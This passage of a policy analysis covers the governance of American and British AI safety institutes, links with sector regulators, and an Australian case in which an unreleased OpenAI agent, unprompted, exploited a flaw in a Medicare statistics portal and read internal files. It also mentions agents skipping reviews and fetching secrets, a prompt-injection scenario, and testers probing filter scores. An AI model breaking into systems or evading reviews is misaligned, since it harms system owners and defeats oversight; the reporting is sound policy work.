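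Congress had begun asking questions before August, the month the Associated Press gives. On 26 June, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. He only copied in the commerce secretary, who is nominally in charge of the centre. Budd supported the National Security Agency's new role in assessing models, but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre continue its work alongside the agency and, "to the extent possible", to allow publication. He argued that published findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

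Neither letter was binding. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls that power, so Khanna could not use it on his own. Still, a conservative Republican and a progressive Democrat objected to the same pause within seven weeks of each other, so the complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, the White House helped run it from about the time of Burns's removal, well before the June pause. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was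 informal.

These sources are all anonymous, but they have different interests. The Information relied on serving officials who were explaining the plan, while the Associated Press relied on former officials who feared reprisals against current staff. Because they agree on the main point, it is fairly likely to be true.

The informal reporting line is itself a problem, because a formal transfer would normally produce a document setting out who may instruct the centre and about what. Without one, staff may not know whether a call from the White House is a question or an order, and Congress has no document to request. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but the pause in reports shows that White House officials were willing to decide what the public could read.

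Some people welcome the move, because closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's experience in June also gives them a good argument that independence is of little use to an evaluator nobody consults. Before the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fall had reportedly been briefed on their abilities, and his staff seem to have tested one of them. Transformer found that this work had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. A White House official also told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

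Britain offers some support for the same view. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has influence that the American centre lacks, yet it has published regularly. The American centre had been under joint management for about six months when The Information described the arrangement. In that time it became subject to limits on publication and lost a director, though the extra money may still come.

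A written rule giving the centre's director the last word on its technical reports would be a simple way to get most of the benefit. The centre's staff could still brief the president as often as he likes.

A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law, which Transformer argues would help insulate it from political influence. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some members have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because promoting economic growth may conflict with testing for safety. A law that only required the centre to exist would not have prevented the dismissal in April or the pause in June. To prevent them, it would have to limit the grounds for removing the director and specify who decides on publication.

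### The British institute under the same questions

The British institute's legal position is no stronger. It has been a unit of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, when the government abolished the science department that had housed it. No statute gives its director a fixed term. Ministers set its remit, and in 2025 they told it not to focus on bias or freedom of speech.

| Part | American centre, 2026 | British institute |
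|---|---|---|
| Head | The Commerce Department appoints; the White House reportedly removed its first choice in April | The government appoints; no statute limits dismissal |
| Budget | Congress votes it | Ministers set it within totals that Parliament approves |
| Tests | The administration sets the tasks; developers decide which unreleased models to share | Ministers set the remit; developers decide which unreleased models to share |
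| Publication | White House officials ordered a pause in June | It publishes regularly; no statute protects its right to |
| Staff | Some from AI companies; the first director later joined one | Many from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies |

General civil service law gives some protection by requiring departments to appoint most officials on merit after an open competition, which makes it harder for a minister to install a friend. The civil service code also requires officials to be objective and to set out evidence accurately, so a minister who asked an evaluator to change a number would be asking them to breach the code. But the code also forbids officials to frustrate ministers' decisions, including a decision not to publish.

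The institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because evaluators see trade secrets, unpatched security flaws and classified information about weapons. But the agreements also make it hard for staff to say publicly that they think a report is too lenient on a company. Under British employment law, a term in such an agreement is void if it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, for instance about a danger to health or safety. This protection does not apply if the disclosure is itself a crime, as it may be when official secrets are involved.

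Letting developers comment on draft reports raises a similar difficulty. A developer can correct factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker. It can also argue that a worrying result needs more context, or that the report should wait until after the launch. Readers see only the final text, so they cannot tell a corrected mistake from a softened judgement unless the institute says what it changed.

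Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has dealt with a similar problem. It forecasts the public finances and has to discuss its forecasts with the Treasury, even though they may reflect badly on the Treasury's policies. Before each forecast, it publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers. The House of Commons Treasury committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of the office's chair. The office has these protections despite having no power over taxes or spending, so a body doesn't need to be a regulator to have them. An AI institute could publish a similar log of its contacts with developers, listing who saw a draft, how long they had to review it, and which findings changed afterwards.

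### Staff who know the companies from inside

Both institutes recruit from the companies they test. In July, the head of AI safety at the American centre was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. In Britain, many recruits from AI companies took a pay cut to join. The British institute's interim director in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so not all of the institute's outside ties are commercial.

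Evaluators who have trained frontier models at a company know where a developer's own tests are likely to be weak and which explanations for a bad result are implausible. But they may go easy on former colleagues, or on a company that might hire them next. They may also own shares whose value depends on the reputation of the product they are testing.

American law is strictest about shares. A criminal statute bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests unless they have a waiver or an exemption. Ethics rules also normally keep them off matters involving a former employer for a year. After leaving government, they may work for a company, as Kelly did, but may not represent it before the government on specific matters they handled in office. British officials must declare relevant interests, and many need permission to take an outside job in the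 first year or two after leaving.

These rules handle individual conflicts of interest reasonably well, but they do less about the industry's general appeal as an employer. An evaluator who never tests a former employer may still hope for a job at one of its rivals, and the pay gap makes this plausible. Regularly publishing how many staff join from AI companies, how many leave for them, and how many recuse themselves from particular tests would help outsiders judge the problem without naming anyone.

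### Has industry captured the institutes?

Political scientists call a regulator "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. A safety institute has no legal powers to misuse, so capture would have to appear in its findings. The argument has four premises:

1. The institute needs the companies' consent to test their unreleased models.
2. Its staff have worked for those companies and may do so again.
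3. The staff therefore see the risks much as the companies do.
4. People with these needs and views write softer findings, perhaps without noticing.

If all four hold, published results understate the problems with the companies' models.

Both institutes depend on companies for access to models, except those with published weights, which they can test without asking. Companies also depend on the institutes. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. A company that ended the arrangement after a harsh report would lose free expert testing and would have to explain why it had withdrawn.

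The second premise is also true, but there is no easy remedy. Few people outside the industry can test a frontier model properly, so an institute that refused to hire from the companies would probably miss more problems. That would make the companies look better, just as timid writing does.

The British evidence on staff outlook mostly contradicts the argument. Mint reports that staff privately voice the same worries about new AI systems that led the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to speak out in September, and that many want more government intervention. This is one columnist's account, but people who leave an AI company for lower public pay are plausibly more worried than those who stay.

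A shared outlook could still influence which subjects the institutes study. Researchers from frontier companies may find biological weapons and loss of control more urgent than privacy or unfair treatment by an ordinary product. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the American focus on national security overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But governments chose that focus in both countries, so recruitment can explain only part of it.

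Findings about bad conduct and weak safeguards are the best test of the fourth premise, because no company wants them. The British institute has published several, including that it bypassed every system's safeguards, the part Anthropic's Mythos 5 played in its July incident, and GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. High hacking scores are a poor test, because a report that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest British cyber range advertises the model's ability even if it alarms the public.

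These reports show that dependence on companies does not always produce lenient findings. They do not rule out occasional omissions, because nobody outside the institute knows what it left out. A public register of every evaluation, with its date and whether a report followed, would let outsiders count the evaluations that had no report. The institute could list an unreleased model under a code name until its launch.

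Political control explains the American centre's record better than capture by industry does. Some evidence does suggest capture. NIST describes the centre on its page as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and the evaluations the centre published after the pause spared American companies. However, the White House gave the instruction to pause, and OpenAI had called for a stronger centre only the week before, according to Gizmodo. The removal of Burns is even harder to attribute to an industry that wanted a friendly evaluator. A government that wants its own companies to win may suppress bad news about them without being asked.

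### One agency and a secret threshold

The June 2026 executive order creates a different problem because it appears to concentrate power in one official, the director of the National Security Agency. The director sets the classified threshold for covered frontier models and, as the Federation of American Scientists reads the order, also decides which models meet it. Budd noted that the director also decides when the government should share these assessments with developers and researchers.

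Even an honest director could make a mistake that nobody else was able to notice. A less scrupulous one could lower the threshold to examine a model that the agency wanted to see early, or raise it to spare a favoured company the wait. The agency also has its own interests. It gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, and by April it was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Mitchell, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was in open conflict with the company. The agency should therefore not be the only judge of the threshold, although none of this shows that the threshold is biased.

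The agency has a fair defence. It probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, and secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game. While the scheme is voluntary, a mistaken designation also does limited harm, because it leads only to a request for early access. If Congress made that access compulsory, a mistake could delay a product against its developer's will, and the developer would want an explanation.

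The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation compares its proposal to FedRAMP, the programme under which independent assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them. It accepts that another step would take time and money but considers both manageable.

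This would provide a second expert opinion and protect it from the companies. It would provide less protection from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, would choose the assessors. The intelligence committees of Congress are more independent of the department. They already oversee the agency's secret work and could confidentially receive the threshold, every change to it and the list of designated models.

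## Working with sector regulators

A safety institute usually tests a model before anyone has built a product on it, while a sector regulator usually sees only the product, after customers have started to use it. Suppose a model follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document. A bank's assistant built on that model might reveal a customer's balance, a hospital's note-taking tool might write a false dose into a record, and a phone app might forward its user's messages. The financial, medical and data regulators would each get a complaint about a different product, and none of them would have obvious reason to suspect the model. An institute could find the common cause fairly quickly, but it would not know which hospitals had bought the tool.

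The institute also lacks the regulators' knowledge of the consequences of errors. An error in one answer out of fifty may be tolerable in an app that recommends films but not in one that calculates drug doses.

### Five ways to connect them

The easiest way for an institute to work with a sector regulator is a *referral*, in which the institute sends the regulator a particular finding that affects its sector. The regulator can act on the finding only if someone at the institute realises that the sector uses the model and someone at the regulator can judge a technical report.

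A *memorandum of understanding* is a written agreement between two public bodies on what information each will share with the other, how quickly, and who may see it. It makes referrals routine. British regulators have many of these agreements, including one between the Financial Conduct Authority and the data protection regulator. They are not normally legally binding, and they cannot authorise a disclosure that a statute forbids.

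Under a *secondment*, one body lends a member of staff to another, often for about a year. An evaluator seconded to a medicines regulator could explain why a good test score means less than it seems to, which is hard to convey in a memorandum. But the evaluator will also remember confidential results from earlier tests, so the two bodies have to agree in advance on what the evaluator may use.

In a *joint test*, the institute provides the model and methods, and the regulator provides a realistic setting. Finance has a precedent in the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to attack a financial firm's live systems with its consent. A version with a frontier model as the attacker could show whether a model can defeat an organisation whose staff are actively defending it, which the British institute's cyber ranges left open. Such a test would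 need careful containment, as the institute's July incident showed.

A *shared laboratory* gives several regulators the same equipment, specialists and access to models. The European Union is planning something close to this. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to develop a secure testing platform by the end of 2026, and an EU capacity for evaluating AI models is to follow in 2027. The platform's stated purpose is to help organisations use AI for cyber defence quickly and safely, so tests that a regulator needed for a case against a developer might get low priority.

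Few regulators could staff their own laboratory, so sharing one makes economic sense. But a referral route and one or two secondments would cost far less and could start within weeks.

### What the law has to allow

An institute's unpublished results are often the ones a regulator most needs, but they may contain trade secrets, unpatched security flaws or classified information. The British institute generally holds these results under agreements with developers and the law of confidence. To show one to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), it needs the developer's consent or a legal ground for sharing it without consent.

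The law restricts what regulators can share with the institute more tightly than what the institute can share with them. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is a crime for the financial authorities to disclose confidential information about a firm without consent, unless an exception applies. Such an exception, called a *gateway*, lets information pass to a named kind of recipient for a stated purpose. A financial supervisor that knew which banks relied on a faulty model could not send the institute a list of them without consent or a gateway. The communications and data regulators work under similar restrictions.

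A law that connected the two sides properly would have to settle several points:

- which bodies may receive a test result, and for what purpose;
- whether passing it on overrides the institute's promises to the developer;
- what the recipient may disclose further, for instance to a foreign regulator or in reply to a freedom of information request;
- whether the recipient may use the result as evidence against the developer.

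The most difficult question is whether a regulator can use an institute's test results as evidence. Developers that share models voluntarily have a good reason to share less if every result can be used this way, but a regulator that can use none of them may know of a danger and be unable to act on it. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator treat a result as grounds for opening its own inquiry, but require it to collect evidence with its own powers. The developer would get a fair chance to answer, and the institute would not have to give evidence against the companies it depends on. This works only if the regulator has powers over the developer, and many sector regulators do not.

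The British government's recent amendments to its cybersecurity bill would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The limit would apply to information shared under the bill, not to the institute's test results. If Parliament applied the same limit to test results, it would exclude Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, four of the ten members of the international network of institutes.

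### Britain's existing regulators

The British government set out its approach to regulating AI in a white paper in March 2023, seven months before it had an AI safety institute. The paper listed five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields and proposed no new regulator. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* quotes Ellie Sweet, then a senior official on AI regulation, explaining at a seminar that it was better to have "our existing expert regulators" interpret the principles than to build a whole new framework.

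The policy of relying on sector regulators survived the change of government in July 2024. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Lords exchange in which a peer described this policy, then turned to the new burdens the cybersecurity bill would create.

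One strength of the approach is that a medicines regulator already knows what a clinical trial should show, which a new AI body would take years to learn. The weakness is that the principles have no legal force of their own. A regulator can apply the "safety" principle to a chatbot only where a statute already gives it power over the chatbot's provider, and most of those statutes cover the firm that uses a model rather than the firm that trained it.

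The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum handles most of the coordination. The competition, data and communications regulators set it up in 2020, and the FCA joined a year later. The forum has no powers, but its members use it to compare plans, do joint research and avoid giving companies contradictory advice. In 2024 it opened a pilot service that answered questions from firms whose products fell under more than one regulator. Its four members do not include the safety institute or the medicines regulator, so the institute would have to share findings about a model used in hospitals some other way.

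In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked outside organisations, the Information Commissioner's Office said it had regular supervisory contact with both companies and was "monitoring developments closely". ITPro's *Reports* quotes the statement and cautions against expecting a crackdown, because the office had just proposed a sandbox that would temporarily exempt firms from parts of data protection law. The office became the Information Commission on 30 September, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). It can demand information and impose large fines. Its authority covers personal data, however, so an agent that broke into a server and read only program files might be outside it.

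**Finance.** The institute's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview gave the Bank of England and the FCA an obvious reason to take an interest, because banks are rich targets and depend on each other's systems. Supervisors deal with individual banks in confidence, so outsiders see little of what they ask. The model's three successes against a weakly defended network justify asking every bank how it would cope with a large increase in the number of competent attackers, but not concluding that any particular bank would fail.

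The financial authorities have unusually good tools for such a follow-up. Their operational resilience rules require banks to identify their important services and keep disruption within set limits. The Treasury can designate a technology supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the authorities can then make rules for that supplier directly. An AI developer could qualify if enough banks came to depend on its model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury committee urged the authorities to run stress tests specific to AI, which the institute would be well placed to help design.

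**Communications and medicines.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images that people had made with its Grok tool. It used the Online Safety Act, which concerns how a service affects its users, so evidence from the live service mattered more than any test before release. Since 2024 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, has run a scheme called AI Airlock, in which it works with makers of AI medical devices on the difficulties of assessing them. The MHRA regulates software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. This normally excludes a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms, even though it may answer far more medical questions than any approved device.

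All four regulators ordinarily begin with a firm, a service or a product in their own field, not with a test of an unreleased model. Somebody therefore has to translate the institute's results into a question about a bank or a device before the regulators can use them.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Cybersecurity is the area where Britain has come closest to writing the missing connection into law. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations on the security of essential services. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), an organisation covered by the bill would have to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and send a report within 72 hours.

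The bill divides supervision among sector regulators. Ofcom would supervise data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) adds that the data regulator would supervise medium and large companies that manage other firms' IT, while the energy department and the energy regulator would jointly supervise companies that remotely control large numbers of household appliances. Regulators could also designate a company a "critical supplier" if its failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. That might one day include an AI developer whose model runs in many hospitals, though the government has yet to set out such suppliers' duties in regulations.

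AI was at first missing from the bill. On 5 February 2026 the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer moved an amendment that would have required incident reports to mention any new type of failure involving autonomous or adaptive systems, even if it had been prevented in time (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that parliamentarians were still complaining in July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill. The science department, which had originally sponsored the bill, was abolished that month. The culture department took the bill over and proposed 64 government amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and peer, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute.

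In a speech on 12 October, Kanishka Narayan promised changes on AI. He spoke of reporting incidents and near misses, reducing AI risk in essential services, and making sure that someone could properly review serious AI incidents. He also said that the culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the institute would work out how to respond to incidents involving agents, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The government was more cautious in its own release. It said that ministers would "explore" strengthening the bill, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), and would settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

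Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had already warned that the reporting duty might apply only to victims, pointed out that the announcement said protections would be "considered" and reporting "looked at". ITPro quotes her as finding "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", which was a fair reading of the announcement.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower clause that lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident.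 Both are opinion pieces, and both could be partly right, because a power that applies only after certain incidents may still be broad when it does apply. Miller reports that when MPs debated the bill on 24 November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her.

The amendment answers part of Polo's criticism by proposing a new power that, on Smith's reading, would reach developers, but it would not oblige them to come forward. The government still has to fill in much of the detail through later regulations and a consultation with industry. Miller, whose company HelmGuard found its own agents skipping reviews and trying to fetch secrets from live systems, points out that such near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. He has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but opposition politicians had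 spotted the same gap nine months earlier, as Spencer's February amendment shows.

Ministers rejected two larger ideas, a single cyber regulator and a "kill switch" amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The amendment would have let the state intervene when a model malfunctions, but ministers argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The bill was in its final exchanges between the two Houses by late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)). In early December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming.

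A reporting duty also depends on somebody noticing the incident. Neal Swaelens of the security company Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting must come with real-time monitoring of agents, because companies have repeatedly reported incidents months late. The bill's 24-hour deadline has the same weakness as the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, because the time starts running only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

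### American agencies with powers of their own

In November 2024, the US Commerce Department announced a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which formally linked the US institute with other agencies. The institute chaired the taskforce, and its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and run joint tests in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear security and biology.

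This group used the joint-test model on a larger scale, which made sense because the Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons that NIST lacks. But it connected the institute to security and research agencies, and its founding members did not include the regulators of medicines, banks or consumer products.

The taskforce lost more of its prominence than its function after the Biden administration ended. In June 2025, the renamed centre's tasks still included working with the same departments. A year later, Executive Order 14409 gave the decision on covered frontier models to the National Security Agency. The centre, which had chaired the taskforce, was now one of several advisers in the area where joint testing had advanced furthest.

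Sector regulators continued to work separately. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had cleared more than a thousand medical devices that use AI by 2025, judges each device against its intended use. A company that makes software for detecting strokes on brain scans must show that the software detects them. The FDA does not assess whether the underlying model could also help someone attack a power station, because that is unrelated to the device's intended use.

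The FDA's most useful invention for AI is the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be unacceptable. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The company in the stroke example might plan to retrain its software on scans from newer machines, test it on images it has never seen, and release the update only if it misses no more strokes than before. The company can then make that change without a new application, but any change outside the plan may need one.

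The plan addresses a problem that safety institutes have yet to solve, which is that test results may no longer apply once a developer changes a model. But the plan relies on the manufacturer controlling the changes. If a device runs on a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Google, the supplier may update the model for reasons unrelated to strokes. The manufacturer can pay for a fixed version or retest after each update. The American centre could help by publishing which changes between versions tend to affect reliability, but nothing in its voluntary agreements is designed to get this information to the FDA.

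The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a much broader mandate. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can order companies to answer questions under oath even when it does not suspect a breach. In September 2025 it used that power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

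An agency that polices deception needs to know whether a company's claims are true. If a developer advertises that its agents cannot leave their test environment, an evaluator can check the claim and the FTC can act on the result. The American centre has the evaluators and the FTC has the legal power, so they suit each other better than most pairs of American agencies. Trust is again the difficulty, because developers gave the centre early access to improve their models, not to help a consumer protection case. A federal law on trade secrets also makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. In October the Super Intelligence Force promised a committee to coordinate the Justice Department, the FTC and other enforcers. That committee could write rules for sharing information between the centre and the FTC, but its published purpose concerns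 enforcement and does not mention the centre's test results.

### How the EU divides a case

EU law assigns responsibility for these cases more carefully than British or American law does. Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while *market surveillance authorities*, the national bodies that check products against EU law, supervise most finished AI systems. Where a sector already has an expert authority, the Act usually leaves that authority in charge.

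| What has gone wrong | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model lacks the safety assessment that the Act requires | AI Office |
| A bank's own system for scoring loan applicants treats them unlawfully | The national financial supervisor, acting as market surveillance authority |
| AI in a medical device gives dangerous results | The authority that already supervises medical devices |
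| A chatbot breaks the Act's rules on AI systems, and the same company made its model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| Any of these misuses personal data | Also the data protection authority |

The fourth row comes largely from the 2026 amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original Act already let the Office monitor AI systems built on a provider's own model, but did not make clear how its role fitted with that of national authorities. The amendment made the Office the main supervisor of these systems, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement, border control and financial institutions, and the authorities for regulated products such as medical devices still supervise the AI inside those products.

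OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, and in September 2026 the European Commission also designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, as Stephenson Harwood reports. The Commission therefore supervises the model, the chatbot and the platform under two laws, and 27 national authorities no longer have to work out which of them acts first. If a bank builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model, the financial supervisor remains responsible for overseeing it.

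Article 75 of the Act lets national supervisors obtain information about an AI model through the AI Office, a route that British regulators lack. Suppose a supervisor cannot finish investigating a bank's loan-scoring system because the provider of the underlying model will not hand over necessary information about it. The supervisor can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then uses its own powers to obtain the information and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Both must keep the information confidential under the Act. A supervisor of eurozone banks must also tell the European Central Bank about anything that bears on a bank's soundness.

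The procedure turns a referral into a legal right and protects the provider's secrets better than an informal telephone call would. But the Office decides what is relevant, so a supervisor may not receive information it did not know to ask for. The procedure also starts from a regulator's investigation of a particular system, so it does not by itself require the Office to warn every financial supervisor in Europe when the Office finds a fault in a model that thousands of banks use.

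It also hasn't been tested much. The amending law postponed the duties on high-risk uses such as credit scoring until December 2027, so supervisors can hardly investigate breaches of them yet.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what happens when no such procedure exists. In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual safeguards and asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

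Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates needed to measure each delay. It draws on almost 100 pages of documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time, which is why some reports put the breach on 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
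| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the office of the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

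OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of them and knew but did not disclose it for at least 29. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that this was the wrong choice and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff chose the recipient because they had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for a technical counterpart.

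The government's nine days look better in comparison, but they still show a gap. Services Australia handled the email as an ordinary report of a security flaw. Within four days of reading it, staff had sensibly confirmed the flaw, told the signals directorate (Australia's cyber intelligence agency) and closed the portal. Nobody there thought to tell the AI Safety Institute until an adviser to the minister texted on the afternoon of Saturday 19 September to ask whether Services Australia had done so. Garrett McDonald, its chief information security officer, replied that it had not, because it had focused first on verifying and containing the problem. The adviser suggested informing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

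Which of these bodies had authority over what had happened? Each had some, mostly over the Australian side.

- *Services Australia* controlled the portal and could shut it. It had no power over OpenAI.
- *The Australian Signals Directorate* could give technical help and question OpenAI, which it did from 16 September, but it is an intelligence and security agency, not a regulator of AI companies.
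- *The privacy regulator* enforces a duty to report breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI said it had found no access to personal information, and the duty in any case falls on the organisation that holds the data.
- *The police and prosecutors* can act on unauthorised access to restricted data. The main offence requires someone who intended the access and knew they had no permission, which is awkward when the company says that nobody told the agent to do it.
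- *The AI Safety Institute* could test, monitor and advise, without powers of its own.

A brief for the minister on 18 September described the incident as low impact, with no regulatory implications. But a company's unreleased model had broken into a government system on its own initiative, and no regulator was clearly responsible for dealing with that. This gap was itself a regulatory implication, though the brief may have been right about existing duties. The brief also said there was no evidence of access to "data", which fits poorly with OpenAI's account of files the agent had read.

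The institute was not involved in the first nine days. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald later on the day of the adviser's message. By then the portal had been offline for four days and the signals directorate had arranged a call with OpenAI's security team. The institute could still have helped with questions that the cyber specialists could not easily answer, such as why the agent had looked for a way in, whether other models would do the same, and which other Australian systems it might have tried. The last question mattered because OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

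A memorandum between Services Australia, the signals directorate and the institute could have brought the institute in on 15 September, when the agency confirmed the flaw, or even on 11 September. An evaluator seconded to the directorate would probably have seen why the words "an OpenAI model" in the original email mattered. A joint test with access to the model could have repeated the task on a copy of the portal to see how often the agent broke in. These steps would have improved the response, but even perfect coordination between Australian bodies could have saved only the last nine days.

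Saving the other 83 depends on the developer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed, and was reviewing tests back to November 2025. Kwon said that live monitoring of models in training had already let the company warn the New South Wales government of another break-in within 48 hours. This is a large improvement, but it relies on OpenAI keeping its promise. The Australian government set up a taskforce and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

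A legal duty to report within a day of discovery would have moved OpenAI's email from 10 September to about 13 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. To reduce that delay, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests as well as report what they find. The law would also have to name a recipient who reads the message and knows that the AI Safety Institute should see it too.

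## Should an institute become a regulator?

No Australian body had clear authority over OpenAI when its agent broke into the Medicare portal, and the country's safety institute was among the last to hear of it. One remedy would be to give safety institutes regulatory powers. Opponents argue that this would make institutes worse at testing. Supporters reply that testing achieves little if a developer can ignore the result.

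### The argument for separation

The case for keeping the evaluator and the regulator apart has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A good test of a model depends on the developer's candour.
2. Companies are less candid with a body that can punish them.
3. An evaluator without powers therefore learns more than one with powers.

The first premise holds for the deepest tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers direct access to its classifier scores, the numbers its filters use to judge a request. With these scores, testers can tell which wording came closest to working instead of guessing from refusals. The company and the testers spoke daily in critical phases. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers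 frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

A law could compel a company to hand over the scores and the unprotected versions, but it could not easily make an engineer mention that one filter has always been weak. The premise is therefore strongest for such informal hints, and it fails for models with published weights, which anyone can test without the developer's help.

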